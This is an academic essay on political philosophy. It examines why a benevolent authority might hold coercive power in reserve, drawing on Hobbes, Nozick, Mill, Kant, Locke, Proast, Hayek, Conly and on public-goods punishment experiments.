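# Coercive power held in reserve: why a benevolent authority should be reluctant to use force, and where that reluctance fails

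## The argument and its terms

The restraint argument is the claim that a benevolent authority should hold enforcement power but use it only above a high threshold and after trying milder means. Enforcement power is the standing ability to coerce people, whether or not its holder ever uses it. Versions of the claim are familiar from everyday thinking about parents and police officers. Political philosophers have debated it for states, theologians for God, and some recent writers for a hypothetical superintelligent machine that would watch over people. It is unclear why an authority that will hardly ever use force should keep the means to do so, or why one with good reason to keep the means should hold back. Defenders of the argument try to show that it is reasonable for an authority both to keep the power and to rarely use it.

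It runs in five steps.

1. Some people will do serious wrong, or will fail to cooperate, unless they expect someone to stop them.
2. An authority that is able to stop them deters wrongdoers and reassures everyone else, mostly without acting.
3. Every use of force has costs, even when the authority means well.
4. A benevolent authority can misjudge the danger, or the remedy.
5. So it should hold the power, and use it only above a high threshold and after milder means.

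Step 2 describes two effects, deterrence and assurance. Deterrence prevents an act by making the expected penalty outweigh the expected gain, and it works on people who would profit from the wrong. Assurance gives people who are already willing to cooperate enough confidence that others will too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts, Thomas Hobbes noticed that many contracts require one party to perform first, which is foolish for anyone who cannot make the other party follow. A power that can compel the second party removes the first party's reason to hold back, and it may never have to compel anyone. John Rawls thought that even a well-ordered society presumably needs a coercive sovereign, although its sanctions "may never need to be imposed". The argument depends on this, because if enforcement power worked only when used, the benefits in step 2 would always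 come with the drawbacks in step 3, and there would be no case for holding it in reserve.

Suppose that using force does harm C and would prevent harm H, and that the authority's belief that H is coming has probability p of being right. On average, force is worth using only if pH > C, or equivalently H > C/p. Step 3 supplies C; if force did no harm, the prospect of preventing any harm at all would justify it. Step 4 lowers p. An authority that is right half the time should use force only to prevent harms more than twice as large as C, and one that is right a tenth of the time should use it only to prevent harms more than ten times as large. If a warning has probability w of making force unnecessary, warning first avoids wC of harm on average, and is better as long as waiting adds less expected harm than that.

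This is crude because it puts freedom and injury on a single scale, which many philosophers would refuse to do. But it shows some things that the five steps leave out. An authority that misjudges will overlook real dangers as well as imagine false ones, and where H is enormous, even a small p can make force worth using. So step 4 favours restraint only if mistaken force is generally worse, or harder to repair, than mistaken patience. The preference for milder means also holds only while delay does little harm.

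Robert Hughes, a philosopher of law whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues differently for a conclusion close to step 5. He holds that a state can be entitled to make a law without being entitled to enforce it. Whether it may enforce the law depends partly on facts nobody can settle in advance, such as whether people would comply without coercion and what harm the coercion would do.

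### Coercion, and whether a justified threat is coercive

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two types of coercion, physical and volitional. Physical coercion moves or confines a person's body, as when a guard locks a prisoner in a cell. Volitional coercion works through the victim's own choice, usually by threat.

Most recent discussion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which dealt only with the volitional type and set out six conditions. Together, these require that one person wants to keep another from doing something and threatens to bring about a consequence if she does it, one that would make doing it worse for her than not doing it. She must find the threat credible and refrain partly to make the consequence less likely.

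These conditions give an odd result when applied to an authority that seldom acts. A would-be thief who stays at home for fear of prison meets all of them, so the law has coerced him although no officer has touched him. A thief who steals anyway and goes to prison fails the fifth condition, because he did what the threat was meant to prevent. On Nozick's account the threat did not coerce him, and neither did the imprisonment, since it is direct force. Other writers disagree and count imprisonment as coercion. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had called it "the paradigm form of coercion" three years earlier, and Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, rejects the whole tradition that identifies coercion with pressure on the will through threats. For Anderson, coercion is the use of a power that some agents have to enforce their decisions on others. This definition includes handcuffs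 as well as threats, and it includes a standing threat such as the criminal law even where no one can identify a particular act that the law changed.

The definition of coercion that suits the restraint argument covers both types: making someone act or refrain from acting by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. The condition about alternatives follows Serena Olsaretti, who holds that a person acts involuntarily when she does something because she has no acceptable alternative. On this definition, an authority that rarely uses force may still be coercing a great many people every day through the threat in the background. Restraint reduces the number of people the authority handcuffs, jails or singles out for a threat, but not the number who behave as they do because they know it could do these things.

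Writers also dispute whether a justified threat coerces at all. Kiener compares a robber who will shoot unless he gets the money with a police officer who will shoot unless a suspect drops his gun. On what philosophers call a moralised view, only the robber coerces. This view relies on a baseline, the situation used to judge whether a proposal makes its hearer worse off. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens but a threat when compared with what ought to happen, and a slave who obeys seems plainly coerced. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, in an influential 1987 book, used the moral baseline throughout. On his account, a threat proposes to leave someone worse off than he ought to be,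 and it coerces if he has no reasonable choice but to give in.

William Edmundson pointed out that, on this view, a state's threat to punish a thief justly is not coercive, because just punishment does not leave the thief worse off than he ought to be. By the same reasoning, most law enforcement in a just state is not coercive either.

If Edmundson is right, step 3 loses much of its content before any disadvantages of force are considered, because an authority whose force was always just would never coerce anybody. Wertheimer and several others avoid this conclusion by allowing that a threat can be wrong so far as it goes, and therefore coercive, yet justified overall by other considerations. The non-moralised view is simpler. It holds that the robber and the officer both coerce, and that the question of justification comes afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical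 reason to prefer a neutral definition. A state can use the same tools to enforce good laws or to drive people from their homes, depending only on what a leader or a parliament chooses, so people living under that power have reason to monitor those tools even while they are being used well. The drawback, Kiener notes, is that writers who define coercion neutrally often admit that the definition alone does not settle when coercion cancels consent or excuses a wrong, though none of the five steps depends on settling this.

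### Authority and benevolence

"Authority" can mean a power that people obey or a power that has a right to their obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the first kind de facto authority. A state has it when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right. The entry distinguishes three versions of the right itself. The weakest is a liberty, where the state is justified in issuing and enforcing directives but nobody has a duty to comply. A stronger version adds a power to create duties, so that a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a new obligation. The fullest is a right to rule, which includes both the liberty and the power, and which the subjects' duties correspond to.

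The restraint argument is about when an authority is at liberty to use force. It can be made without settling whether anyone owes the authority obedience, and it does not presuppose that the authority is legitimate. "Benevolent authority" here means only an agent or institution that holds enforcement power and aims at the good of those subject to it.

The old idea of ruling for the sake of the ruled appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates tells Thrasymachus that ruling is a craft like any other, and that a craft is practised for the benefit of the person it serves. *The Rule of Reason* (Barney, 2022) uses this passage to explain why Plato's philosophers govern. But a doctor who works for his patients' good can still be incompetent or answer to nobody, and so can a benevolent ruler. John Stuart Mill admired Plato for insisting that government takes skill, but thought he was wrong to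 want a scientific governor "not responsible for any part of his conduct" to his fellow citizens.

Benevolence also does not determine how much of people's lives an authority directs. A guardian uses force only to stop serious harm and leaves people's other choices to them. A supreme ruler has no equal or superior and directs how people live, even if for their own good. Paternalism, which is interfering with someone against their will for their own good, is part of the ruler's role but mostly outside the guardian's. Plato uses "guardian" differently. The Guardians of the *Republic* are to order the city and its private citizens after the pattern of the good, which makes them supreme rulers, or good despots, by the definitions here.

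### What reluctance is

Reluctance is a settled disposition to use force only above a high threshold. An armed officer is reluctant in this sense if she could lawfully have drawn her gun on many occasions but, on her own judgement, left it in the holster. Force can also be absent for other reasons. An unarmed bystander does nothing during an armed robbery because of incapacity. A disarmed state doesn't invade its neighbour because of renunciation, having given up the means it once had. An officer who needs a warrant to enter a locked house may be strong enough to break down the door, but the law forbids it. John Locke, quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, held that an officer with authority to arrest a man in the street becomes no better than a robber if he breaks into the man's house to do it.

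On an ordinary day these cases look the same, because no force occurs in any of them. They differ in what would happen if things got worse. The bystander would still do nothing, the disarmed state would need time to rearm, and the officer at the door would have to persuade a judge. The armed officer could act at once without anyone's agreement, so she deters people in a way that the bystander does not. People also have less protection against her than against the officer at the door, because her restraint is a disposition, which can change without anyone's permission. In practice, most armed officers are bound by law as well as by habit.

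Reluctance to use force is also different from reluctance to hold office, for which Plato is the great source. In the *Republic* (520d), Socrates says that the city whose future rulers are "least eager to rule" is the best governed and the freest from faction. Barney finds two principles in Plato's text. The weaker is that the right people will want some inducement to rule, such as money, honour or a penalty for refusing, because ruling benefits the ruled and not the ruler. The stronger is that only people with something better to do should govern, because those who want power fight over it, and the fighting ruins them and the city. Plato's candidates are philosophers, who would rather be doing philosophy, so the founders of the city have to compel them to rule. Buckels, in *Compulsion to Rule in Plato's Republic* (2013), argues that Plato designed the philosophers' education to produce rulers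 who do not want to rule, because no others rule well.

Reluctance to hold office does not make Plato's rulers reluctant to use force. In the same conversation, Socrates says that the law binds the citizens together by persuasion and compulsion, and he shows no sign of wanting less compulsion. Conversely, a politician may campaign for office all her life and, once there, never call out the troops. Plato's point gives the restraint argument some support, because a ruler who would be glad to leave office has little motive to use force to stay. But the argument's defenders worry mostly about force that a well-meaning ruler uses for other people's sake, and a distaste for office does not protect against that.

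### Where the objections strike

Four objections recur, and they apply to different steps. Republican political theorists object to the first half of step 5, the advice to hold the power. They say that people are dominated when someone else has a power to interfere with them that they do not control, even if it is never used. The armed officer cannot meet this objection by keeping her gun holstered, because the objection is to what she could do.

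Doubts about credibility concern step 2. Deterrence and assurance both depend on what people expect the authority to do, and an authority that has long refrained from using force gives them some reason to expect that it will refrain again. If they do expect this, Nozick's fourth condition, that the threat be credible, fails, and the thief no longer stays at home.

The other two objections are to the authority's sparing use of its power, rather than to its having that power. The first is that an authority that could have stopped a harm but chose to wait seems answerable for it in a way that an unarmed bystander is not. The second is that while the authority tries milder means, it may lose its only chance to use force effectively. This objection is most serious with rogue actors, meaning people, groups, states or machines that would cause grave harm and that ordinary norms and penalties do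 not restrain.

No single change to the argument answers all of these objections. If the authority used force more readily, its threats would be more credible and it would be to blame for fewer omissions and delays, but republicans would object just as much. Giving up the power would satisfy them and remove most of the blame for failing to act, since nobody expects the unarmed to stop an armed man. But the people in step 1 would then have no reason to expect anyone to stop them.

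## Why an authority needs the means to enforce

In *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter on why people set up a state, Hobbes wrote that covenants "without the sword, are but words". A covenant is a contract in which at least one side promises to perform later. Hobbes thought that without a power to enforce it, nobody could safely perform first.

Hobbes's argument requires only a few bad people and some uncertainty about who they are. His causes of quarrel include competition, which makes people attack for gain, and diffidence, his word for distrust, which makes them attack for safety. Because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, others who would be glad to live quietly "within modest bounds" attack too, but only because it is dangerous to wait. Hobbes does not blame them, since he holds that the laws of nature always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act peaceably only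 once they have some security that others will too. A man who kept every promise where nobody else kept any would "make himself a prey to others".

So Hobbes wants the sword for assurance as well as deterrence. He also thought this power had to be permanent, because people who unite behind one commander for a battle or a war fall out among themselves once the enemy has gone. War, for Hobbes, consists less in fighting than in a known readiness to fight, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. If that is right, peace also depends on what people expect, and a power that nobody ever sees in action can keep it. The argument for restraint relies only on this much of Hobbes, and not on his further claim that subjects submit their judgement to the sovereign's on everything that concerns the common peace. Hobbes himself allowed punishment only to correct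 the offender or to guide others, and called revenge without any such aim cruelty.

### Deterrence

The punishment, Hobbes says, must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant. This is correct if punishment is certain, which it seldom is. Let G be what a wrongdoer would gain, F the penalty, and q the chance that he suffers it. If he goes by average results, the threat deters him when

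qF > G.

If someone would gain 100 from a wrong and has a 50% chance of being punished, a penalty above 200 deters them. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. When everyone who might commit the wrong faces a large enough penalty for the odds, and believes the threat, nobody commits it and the authority never imposes the penalty.

Deterrence depends on the wrongdoer's own estimate of q, so a threat that people do not believe deters nobody, however large the penalty. It also depends on how much doing wrong raises the chance of punishment. If a careless authority punishes one innocent person in ten, a would-be wrongdoer faces a 10% chance of punishment even if he does nothing wrong. Doing wrong then adds only 40 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 250. If the authority punished the innocent as often as the guilty, no penalty would deter anybody. Even an authority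 with no concern for the innocent would therefore have a reason to avoid punishing them.

The same condition also affects how strong an authority should be. Suppose 100 people could each commit some wrong, with gains ranging evenly from 0 to 100. An expected penalty of qF deters everyone who would gain less than qF.

| Expected penalty (qF) | People who commit the wrong | Total punishment, on average |
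|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, total punishment is greatest when the authority is half as strong as it would need to be to deter everyone. Cutting the expected penalty from 100 to 50 lets 50 people commit the wrong and raises total punishment from nothing to its maximum, so someone who dislikes force may have reason to prefer the stronger authority. This result holds only if there is a limit to what people stand to gain. If a few people want something so badly that no penalty outweighs it, even a very strong authority will end up using force on them. The table also leaves out whatever people lose by living under so strong a power.

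### Assurance

Suppose two farmers could drain their land by digging a ditch, each doing half. If both dig, each gains 4. Half a ditch drains nothing, so a farmer who digs alone gains 0. A farmer who stays away and works his own field gains 3 whatever the other does. Neither wants to cheat, because digging together is the best result for both. But a farmer who thinks the other will dig with probability p expects 4p from digging, so he digs only if 4p > 3, or if he is more than 75% sure of the other. Two well-meaning farmers who are each only 60% sure that the other will dig will both stay away.

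Now suppose an authority imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who stays away. Staying away is then worth 1, and a farmer will dig if he is more than 25% sure that the other will. The same two farmers now both dig, so neither pays the fine. Each also knows that the fine gives the other a reason to turn up, so each should be more confident than before that the other will dig.

The problem becomes one of deterrence if a farmer who stays away can rob his neighbour's orchard while the neighbour digs, and so gain 5 instead of 3. Without a fine, even a farmer who is certain that his neighbour will dig does best by robbing him. A fine of 1 cancels the advantage of robbing over digging but reassures nobody. A fine of 2 makes a farmer willing to dig if he is more than half sure that his neighbour will.

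The two cases look the same from outside, because an observer sees only an undug ditch. An authority that mistakes fear for greed will threaten more than it needs to. For the honest farmers who were each 60% sure, a fine of just over 0.6 would have been enough, and a conversation between them might have been enough too.

A payment could also replace the fine. If the authority paid 2 to anyone who dug, a farmer would again need to be only 25% sure, but the authority would have to pay out 4 every time both dug. The fine costs nothing to impose when it works, because nobody incurs it. Sefton, Shupp and Walker point out this asymmetry between threats and rewards in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (2007). Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, had similarly argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that military threats succeed best when nobody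 has to carry them out.

### Whether good people would need it

"If men were angels, no government would be necessary", according to a *Federalist* paper usually credited to James Madison. Kavka (1995) disagreed in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*. He thought morally perfect people could still differ about the scope of a principle, the meaning of a moral term or how a principle applies to a particular case, and that some would care about other values more than about reaching agreement. He divided them into compromisers, uncompromisers and avengers, modelling them on the suckers, cheats and grudgers in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Newcomers tend to copy whoever does well, which is not immoral, and Kavka thought that over a very long time such a population might alternate between being dominated by uncompromisers and by avengers.

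Kavka argues that arbitration would not remove angels' need for a government. If they are free to ignore the ruling, those with something more important at stake will ignore it, or will refuse to promise obedience in the first place. If someone forces them to comply, the enforcer is in effect a government.

Critics find the set-up strained. According to *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, it requires that morally perfect people be permitted to fight over their disagreement, with no duty to settle it peacefully, yet that others be permitted to stop them and that a state be the best way to do so. The post argues that under normal conditions angels would recognise one another as angels, and so would know enough to settle a blameless disagreement without force. *Why not anarchism?* (Brennan and Freiman 2022) likewise holds that full compliance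 with justice removes the need for a state. *Domination and enforcement* describes an opposing tradition, which holds that freedom in society requires state enforcement however good people are.

The critics seem right about angels who can recognise each other, but that ability is a large assumption, and the farmers with the ditch lacked it. Both wanted to dig, but even a perfectly good farmer would have stayed in his field if he couldn't tell whether his neighbour was equally good. So enforcement power is useful even if Kavka's argument fails, as long as people cannot know one another's intentions. If his argument succeeds, the authority is in a more awkward position, because some of the people it compels will have done nothing wrong.

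The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, published a more practical objection. A state consists of people, so if people are too self-centred to contribute to clean air, we should expect them to be too self-centred to contribute to good government. Together with the point about angels, this creates a dilemma, since good people do not need a state and bad people cannot run a decent one. Step 1 of the restraint argument avoids the dilemma because it is only the claim that *some* people will do wrong or fail to cooperate, which leaves others who might govern. The objection is stronger against the assumption that the authority will be benevolent, because neither Hobbes nor the arithmetic above gives any reason to think that the better people will end up with the power.

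### Experiments with punishment

Economists study these problems with public-goods games. Each player receives some tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pot, which pays out equally to everyone. The group earns most if everybody puts in everything, but each player earns most by putting in nothing. When players have no way to punish each other, they typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the game goes on.

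In their 1999 working paper *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, even though a player who wanted only money would never pay to do so. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished him.

Sefton and colleagues summarise the published results for groups that stayed together. Without punishment, members contributed an average of 37% of their tokens over ten rounds, and only 18% in the last. With punishment, they contributed significantly more. Because punishing was expensive, these groups earned less in the first round than groups that could not punish, but by the last round they earned about 20% more.

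*Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) describes a related experiment by the same two economists, in which players never met the same person twice. Once players could punish, they raised their contributions to almost 100% within six rounds, but average income was still usually lower than without punishment. Sigmund expected punishment to become rare in later rounds, once most players cooperated, and ideally to survive only as a threat, but the experiment had not shown this.

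Sefton and colleagues came closer to testing it. They put 144 students at Indiana University into groups of four. Each round, a student received six tokens. Each token she kept earned her 10 cents, and each token she gave to the group account earned 5 cents for each of the four members. After ten rounds, a quarter of the groups played ten more under the same rules. In the others, members received six more tokens each round after seeing what everyone had given. Some of these groups could spend the extra tokens on sanctions, which each took 10 cents from another member, some on rewards, which each gave another member 10 cents, and some on either. Each token spent on a sanction or reward cost the student the 10 cents she would have earned by keeping it. The computer shuffled the order of the players every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

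In the first ten rounds, average contributions fell from 53% of tokens to 44%. Groups that could only reward did better for a while and then collapsed. By the last round they spent 3% of their extra tokens on rewards, down from 41%, and contributed less than the groups that could neither reward nor punish. Groups that could only sanction kept their average contributions above half, although they cut their spending on sanctions from 31% of the extra tokens to 16%. The groups with both options contributed and earned the most. Sefton and colleagues see some support here for the idea that people may need to use sanctions to start cooperation, while the threat of sanctions may be enough to keep it going.

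The support is modest. Sixteen per cent is well above zero, and contributions did not differ statistically significantly between the groups that could only sanction and those that could do nothing. The sanctioning groups' earnings rose over the ten rounds but stayed below those in the other three conditions.

The figures for single groups are more revealing than the averages. In one group, average spending on sanctions fell from 3 tokens per member in the first round that allowed them to 0.75 in the last, while members' contributions rose from 2 tokens to 4.5, as the restraint argument predicts. Another group hardly ever used sanctions and contributed nearly everything, but its members had contributed that much before sanctions were allowed. A third group also used sanctions little, and by the end its members were contributing almost nothing. A low rate of punishment is therefore poor evidence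 that a threat is working, because it can also mean that people would have cooperated anyway or that nobody is willing to punish.

One reason for the weak results may be that these sanctions were feeble, since each cost the punisher as much as the target. Gächter told Sefton and colleagues about experiments in which contributions drifted slightly downwards at that ratio, but rose to nearly 100% when a sanction cost the target three times as much as it cost the punisher. This fits the table above, where a half-strength threat led to the most punishment. The length of the game may also matter. Sefton and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they ran twenty rounds of sanctions with three more groups, but in a later study (2008), Gächter, Elke Renner and Sefton found that punishment left groups better off when games ran much longer.

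### Enforcement without a central authority

None of these experiments included an authority. The players punished one another as equals, so the results support anarchists more than Hobbes. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner took the title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) from Hobbes to dispute the assumption that people strongly tempted to break a commitment cannot make it credible unless an outsider enforces it. They studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. In their experiments, as Sefton and colleagues summarise them, promises helped people to cooperate even when nothing enforced them, and helped more when members could also sanction one another. Sanctions without a chance to make promises could leave a group worse off after subtracting the cost of the sanctions. A conference version, *Covenants With and Without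 a Sword: Self-Enforcement is Possible*, adds evidence from outside the laboratory that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke their commitments, without relying on an external authority.

Hobbes accepted that fear of losing allies can enforce some covenants without a state. He imagines a fool who claims that it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody survives for long without allies, and that a known promise-breaker can keep them only through their mistakes.

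Ostrom and her colleagues refute the claim that only a central authority can enforce an agreement. Much of step 2 survives, though, because the fishers and herders they studied still had coercive power, which they held jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) lists non-coercive consensus building among anarchists' ideals, and a village that punishes a man for overfishing falls short of that, even if it barely resembles a state.

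Sigmund explains that sharing out the work of punishing also creates a problem. Someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others does slightly better than the punishers whenever there is a cheat to deal with, because he avoids the burden of punishing. If people copy whoever does best, his type spreads until too few punishers remain, and then the cheats take over. The group could punish those who fail to punish, but then it would need people to punish those who neglect that task, and Sigmund notes that experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment. An authority that pays its enforcers does not depend on volunteers, but it does need people to fund it, and Sigmund points out that paying for enforcement is itself a public good. He also describes a model by James Fowler in which punishers can establish themselves provided that people are free to stay out of the joint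 project. That condition may hold for a fishing cooperative, but it does not hold for protection from violence, because people cannot opt out of living near violent people.

Decentralised punishment is also hard to limit. In a passage from *Democratic Authority* quoted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher David Estlund imagines a society without a criminal justice system. A dozen people say they saw a shopkeeper, Ms Powers, sneaking out of a rival's store just before it burned down. There is no trial, but a year later nobody will speak to her, trade with her or step in when someone attacks her, and she is afraid to leave her house. The blog objects that an anarchist could design something better, and probably one could. But nobody in Estlund's story can decide for everyone that Ms Powers has suffered enough. A neighbour who wants to show mercy can stop shunning her, but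 she will still be in danger from the others. A single authority can settle the matter by holding back, if it is strong enough to make the neighbours hold back too. Where a community is small and settled enough to enforce its own rules fairly, an authority that follows step 5 can leave enforcement to its members and use its own power only when they fail or go too far.

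## Moral reasons not to use force on people

An authority strong enough to make Ms Powers's neighbours hold back still needs a reason to hold back itself. Steps 3 and 4 of the restraint argument, on the harm force does and the authority's own mistakes, are meant to give it one. Writers have defended these steps with arguments about autonomy, the futility of forcing belief, how much a central authority can know, and the chance that it is wrong. These arguments do not all apply to the same uses of force.

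### Autonomy

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may exercise power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, a view known as the harm principle. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", though it is a good reason to argue or plead with him. Mill applied the principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties. He denied that it amounted to selfish indifference, and later in the book he called for people to do much more for one another's good.

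The argument from autonomy is that a competent adult is entitled to direct her own life. Anyone who forces her to do something for her own good replaces her judgement about how to live with his, so her own good does not justify the force, even if his judgement is correct.

Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), reached much the same conclusion from a theory of law. He thought law exists to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's. People disagree about what happiness is, so no general law could be based on it, and nobody may force another person to be happy in a way she has not chosen. Kant imagined a government that cared for its people like a father, and called it the greatest despotism conceivable, because its subjects would have no rights and would depend entirely on the ruler's judgement and kindness. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that he elsewhere called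 a state despotic if the same person makes the laws and carries them out. Paternal government is despotic because of its aim, so it would remain despotic even if those powers were divided.

By this standard, good intentions do not excuse a benevolent authority. It can satisfy Kant only if it pursues people's security and freedom and leaves them to seek happiness themselves. But neither Kant nor Mill opposed all coercion. Kant thought that freedom in a society required coercive laws and that subjects had to obey a law even if they expected it to make them unhappy.

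Mill did not apply his harm principle to children or to societies he considered backward, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at improvement and achieved it. The principle therefore protects only people whom the authority regards as mature, and an authority much cleverer than its subjects might decide that none of them are mature.

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Conly argues against the first premise. She defends forcing people to do what is good for them, judged by their own goals. She argues that people respect one another's choices because they assume adults reason well about how to get what they want, and that psychologists have shown adults often don't. She would grab the arm of a man about to drink anti-freeze that he thinks is a sports drink, even if she had told him what it was and he refused to believe her. She thinks smoking is essentially the same. Smokers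 typically wish they had never started, yet about 20% of American adults still smoked when she was writing, despite public education and financial incentives. She would therefore make cigarettes illegal.

Mill might have grabbed the glass too. Later in *On Liberty*, he allows a bystander to seize a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would warn him and let him cross. Conly doubts that anyone can draw such a line, because a motorcyclist may know that riding without a helmet is dangerous and still not appreciate what a head injury would be like. A tax that prices someone out of smoking has the same effect on him as a ban. So Conly's only test is whether a particular interference does more good than harm, including the harm of being interfered with.

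A review of *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that people often choose bad means to their own ends, but argues that some people who damage their health have made no mistake in reasoning. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, or a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy to stay fertile, cares more about something else. Doctors let competent patients refuse treatment, knowing that some will choose badly, and the reviewer doubts that a theory based only on consequences can justify that right. The reviewer interprets Mill as saying that running one's own life is part of what makes it good, so a state should respect this freedom rather than weigh it against longevity.

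The reviewer also points out that a ban needs penalties. A reckless driver can hardly complain about punishment, since he put other people at risk of death, but it is strange to punish a motorcyclist for putting himself at risk. Conly would rather act against cigarette manufacturers than smokers. That is better, but the state would then be jailing someone for selling people what they want, on the ground that his customers make poor decisions.

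These replies do not show that the harm principle holds without exception. When someone is about to ruin her life by a plain mistake, and stopping her takes only a hand on the arm, Conly's view seems right. But step 3 requires only that forcing people for their own good is bad for them in some way. Conly agrees, since she counts the feelings of the people interfered with as a major drawback, though she thinks force is usually less bad for them than Mill thought.

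Conly thinks the evidence about human irrationality gives no group a claim to autocratic power, because everybody shares the same biases, and she wants an elected government to make the paternalistic laws. This safeguard would not limit an authority that did not share the biases, so something else would have to restrain it.

### Futility

Persecutors who mean well are harder to condemn than cruel ones. In a hypothetical example from Oxford University Press's blog, a man claims to know that his religion is true and that you will go to hell unless you convert. He might think that converting you, by force if necessary, would be an act of charity.

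John Locke wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration* in 1685, the year Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given French Protestants some toleration. The French state was lodging soldiers in Protestant homes to terrorise families into converting. Locke argued that a persecutor who uses such methods to save souls will fail, even if his own religion is the right one. He reasoned that only sincere belief saves a soul, and that fines, prison and torture change what people say and do without changing what they think is true. He thought force would even make things worse, because someone who worships in a way he believes displeasing to God adds hypocrisy to his other sins.

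The futility argument covers only goods that depend on belief, as Locke recognised. He wrote that a medicine he had no faith in might cure him, but a religion he distrusted could not save him. He would let a magistrate order parents to wash their babies if washing prevented a disease, but not to baptise them. His main objection to laws against adults ruining their own health was different and closer to Mill's. He thought the law should protect people's health and property from the fraud and violence of others, not from their own neglect. The futility argument is no objection to a smoking ban for Conly's smokers, because a ban that stopped them smoking would be good for their lungs whatever they believed.

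Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, found a weakness in Locke's own argument. In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), he agreed that force cannot convince anyone, but thought it could help "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He observed that most people take their religion from their upbringing or from people they admire, grow fond of it because it is theirs, and become angry with anyone who asks them to examine it. He argued that if persuasion has failed, a moderate penalty may make them wonder whether it is worth suffering for a belief they have never tested. Proast opposed burning, maiming and starving dissenters, partly because such cruelty turns victims and spectators against the religion it is meant to promote.

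Proast's psychology is plausible. Drivers who have to attend a course on speeding may resent it and still come away persuaded. Locke replied that force could help in this way only "by accident", a phrase Proast quotes in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691). But if penalties regularly lead people to think again, calling the effect accidental will not deter a well-meaning persecutor. John William Tate concludes that Locke abandoned this part of his case in replying to Proast, though he kept other arguments for toleration.

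Proast's scheme penalises dissent, which is a poor sign that someone has failed to think. It would fine a Quaker who had spent years studying both sides, but not a churchgoer who had never thought about the matter. The penalties also cannot stay moderate. Proast admitted that all coercive power "resolves at last into the Sword", since people who refuse to submit to small penalties must eventually face the largest one. A modern parking fine likewise depends on further penalties for not paying it and, in the end, on someone who can take property by force. When an authority estimates C, the harm that force does, it should include what will happen if the person does not give in.

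Locke's better reply was that if rulers have a duty to force people towards the true religion, then every ruler who believes his own religion true must force people towards that. In a later answer, part of which appears in *Locke on Toleration*, Proast protested that he had never defended forcing people into the ruler's religion, only into the true one. But a ruler can aim at the true religion only by aiming at the one he believes to be true, and Locke had already pointed out in the *Letter* that every church is orthodox to itself. Locke's argument now depends on how often rulers are wrong without knowing it, and no longer on whether force can change minds.

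### Knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Directing an economy well takes knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it to a central office. So a central planner will direct people worse than they would direct themselves. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users economise, although most of them don't know why tin has become scarce. He opposed central planning but did not object to a state that uses force to uphold general rules within which people act on what they know.

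Others had applied similar reasoning to how people live. According to the review of Conly's book, Mill claimed that people know their own feelings and circumstances best, but he never claimed that they are the best judges of their own interests. Locke thought that skill in ruling gives a magistrate no special knowledge of anything else. If Locke were dying of a disease whose only remedy was unknown, he thought, the magistrate would have no more right than anyone else to prescribe one.

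But suppose the authority does know. Locke assumed that princes are superior to other people in power but equal to them in nature, and an authority might be superior in both. Hayek conceded in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that there would be little case for liberty if people were omniscient. Even without omniscience, an authority that could observe every idle machine and half-empty ship, and work out in time what to do about them, would have most of what Hayek's planner lacked. People might still object to being watched so closely, but their objection would be about privacy rather than the authority's ignorance.

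Part of the argument survives, because certain facts may not exist until people have made their choices. A student who starts training as a doctor and finds that she hates it may have had no settled feeling about medicine for anyone to discover beforehand. A good enough predictor might still have foreseen her reaction, so this point weakens as the authority gets better at prediction. It is also unclear why superior knowledge should be a reason to use force. An authority that has discovered the remedy for Locke's disease can publish it, and most patients will be glad to take it. It needs force only for those who hear the advice and ignore it, which returns us to the dispute between Mill and Conly.

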